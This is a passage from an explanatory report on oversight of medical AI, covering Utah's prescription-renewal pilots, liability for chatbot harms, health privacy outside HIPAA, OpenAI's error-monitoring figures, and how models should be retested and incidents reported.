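The AI would therefore recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first physician would want more information about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack approval after the second review. Of the 280 requests the AI would decline, about 87 would be suitable for renewal.

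The 97% agreement figure is generous. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had withheld approval, so the second review could only raise it. A recheck of the approvals might have reversed a few. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase had a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the rule of three, at 95% confidence), and that limit would apply only while a physician approves each prescription renewal.

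The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and later called for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused, pointing out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That addresses the immediate concern but not what happens when the reviews stop. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the AI should be required to have access to the patient's health record. Without that record, the AI relies on the pharmacy database and on what the patient remembers to mention.

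Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states oversee, and its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah had four such pilots by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). One lets AI start a treatment. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) describes Nolla Health's app, which scans a patient's face and can prescribe acne treatment. Two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case at least weekly. After that, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, along with every side effect.

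To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Setting these targets in advance is a strength. But 95 agreements in 100 cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 89 to 98%, so the first stage is too small to show that the app meets the agreement target.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

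### Who is liable when advice causes harm

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for a mistake, but it is less clear who is responsible when no doctor signs. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello said that courts had not settled this, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. This insurance could help an injured patient collect money, but it doesn't determine whether the company is legally at fault.

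If a clinician uses the tool, the patient may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the developer. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make developers responsible, because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. This argument is reasonable for faults in the model itself, but less convincing when a hospital connects the model to the wrong records or a clinician approves a draft without reading it.

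Someone harmed by a consumer chatbot usually has no clinician to sue. The best-known lawsuits concern suicide, not ordinary medical advice. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used a Character.AI companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was at fault.

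In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits against the company followed the same month, four over suicides and three over alleged psychological harm.

These cases could establish whether a chatbot is legally a product, but someone harmed by bad medical advice would also have to prove that the advice caused the harm. That can be difficult, as in the bromide case, where the doctors never saw the conversation.

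Injured people in the EU may soon find it easier to claim compensation. A new directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so claimants have to show a defect but not negligence. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

### Health data outside HIPAA

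HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds most healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. It protects a lab result in a hospital's system, but if the patient sends a copy to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally doesn't restrict what the chatbot company does with it. The same is true of symptoms that people type in, readings from their watches and anything the company infers from this data. A hospital that gives its staff an LLM can put the developer under HIPAA by contract, so a developer that also runs a consumer chatbot may handle similar records under two sets of rules.

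Consumers still have some protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC acted against it for sharing users' health data with advertisers. An FTC rule also requires many health apps to tell users about data breaches. Washington State requires consent for many uses of consumer health data and lets residents sue over violations.

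Beyond these rules, users depend largely on the company's own policy, which can change, as OpenAI's did when it dropped the separate space for health chats.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry is broader than health, but it could test the companies' promises about connected medical records.

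### What a 71% fall leaves out

Developers can learn from ordinary use what no test before release will show. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. The figure comes from monitors that look for possible errors in real conversations. OpenAI says health traffic amounts to billions of messages a week.

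It's encouraging that OpenAI measures this, and the fall is large, but the company didn't publish the starting rate. The table shows what a 71% fall would mean for three invented starting rates.

| Flagged before | Flagged after | Still flagged per billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 29 million |
| 1% | 0.29% | 2.9 million |
| 0.1% | 0.029% | 290,000 |

OpenAI also didn't say how serious the problems were. A response that gets the year of a study wrong counts the same as one that gets the dose of a child's medicine wrong. If the drop was mostly in trivial errors, dangerous errors could have fallen by much less than 71%.

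The number of flags also depends on how accurate the monitors are. Suppose they caught 80% of the old model's errors but only 50% of the new model's, perhaps because those errors sound more plausible. A 71% fall in flags would then mean that actual errors had fallen by about 54%. OpenAI could check this by having physicians review random samples of flagged and unflagged responses from both periods.

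GPT-5.5 Instant also came out during those two months, which probably explains part of the improvement. But people may have asked different questions in June than in April, and the company doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

A monitor for factual errors will also miss most omissions, which made up the bulk of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

The most important missing information is users' health outcomes. The Kenyan trial collected this information by phoning patients after their visits. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of users the same questions, and users who have connected their medical records could agree to let researchers check for later emergency admissions. Both methods would miss some people, and the second would require sensitive data, but either would provide more information about safety than a count of flagged answers.

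### Models that change before the results appear

Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and found that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies. OpenAI has since replaced the model and relaunched the product, so the figure describes a version that is no longer available.

Newer models still did badly on one of the same asthma cases, so the fault may not be gone. A developer can't dismiss an old result just because the model has changed, although the old rate may no longer apply.

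Slower studies are more likely to be overtaken by new models. OpenAI had phased out the model tested in the Oxford experiment by the time the study was published. The Kenyan trial enrolled patients for about three months, longer than the gap between OpenAI's March and May releases. A similar trial of a consumer chatbot would probably have had to combine results from different models or pay to keep an old one running. Even the small AMIE study changed models halfway through.

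### Retesting and incident reports

One remedy is to agree on the tests before the model changes. The FDA already lets device makers file a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the maker will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application for each. The August discussion paper covers the harder case of a device that runs on another company's foundation model. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to changes in that model, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract could require notice of every update, or guarantee access to a fixed version until the device maker has finished its tests.

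The FDA also needs to decide what should prompt a new test. Malek's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists "triggers for reassessment" among the subjects the agency has asked for comments on. A new underlying model is an obvious trigger, but new instructions or a different retrieval system can also change a chatbot's advice.

Retesting a chatbot on written cases is much cheaper than repeating a trial. If a model misses 5% of emergencies, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting that its successor misses 10% would need about 430 different emergency cases for each version, by the formula used earlier for trials. That is far more than the four in the Mount Sinai test's main analysis, but a large company could easily afford it. Some of the cases would have to stay private so that developers couldn't train on them. Such a test could catch a worse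 model before release, though it wouldn't show how real users act on the answers.

Incident reports could reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. US device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that their product may have caused a death or serious injury, normally within 30 days. A company whose chatbot isn't a device has no such duty. Its users can complain to the company, and a doctor who suspects the chatbot caused harm may publish a case report, as happened with the bromide poisoning, but neither produces a count of similar cases.

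For a report to be useful, investigators would need the full conversation, the model's version and instructions, any records or documents the software fetched, and what the patient did next. Utah's pilot shows that regulators can require some of this. Doctronic sends the state regular reports, which have included disagreements, rated by medical risk, between its AI and the supervising clinicians.

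People also disagree about who should monitor these tools for problems. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well but don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools they use. Large academic hospitals can do this, but people who use a chatbot at home have no hospital to vet it for them.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device's release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but only if the monitoring can detect harm quickly and someone has the authority to withdraw a model that causes it.
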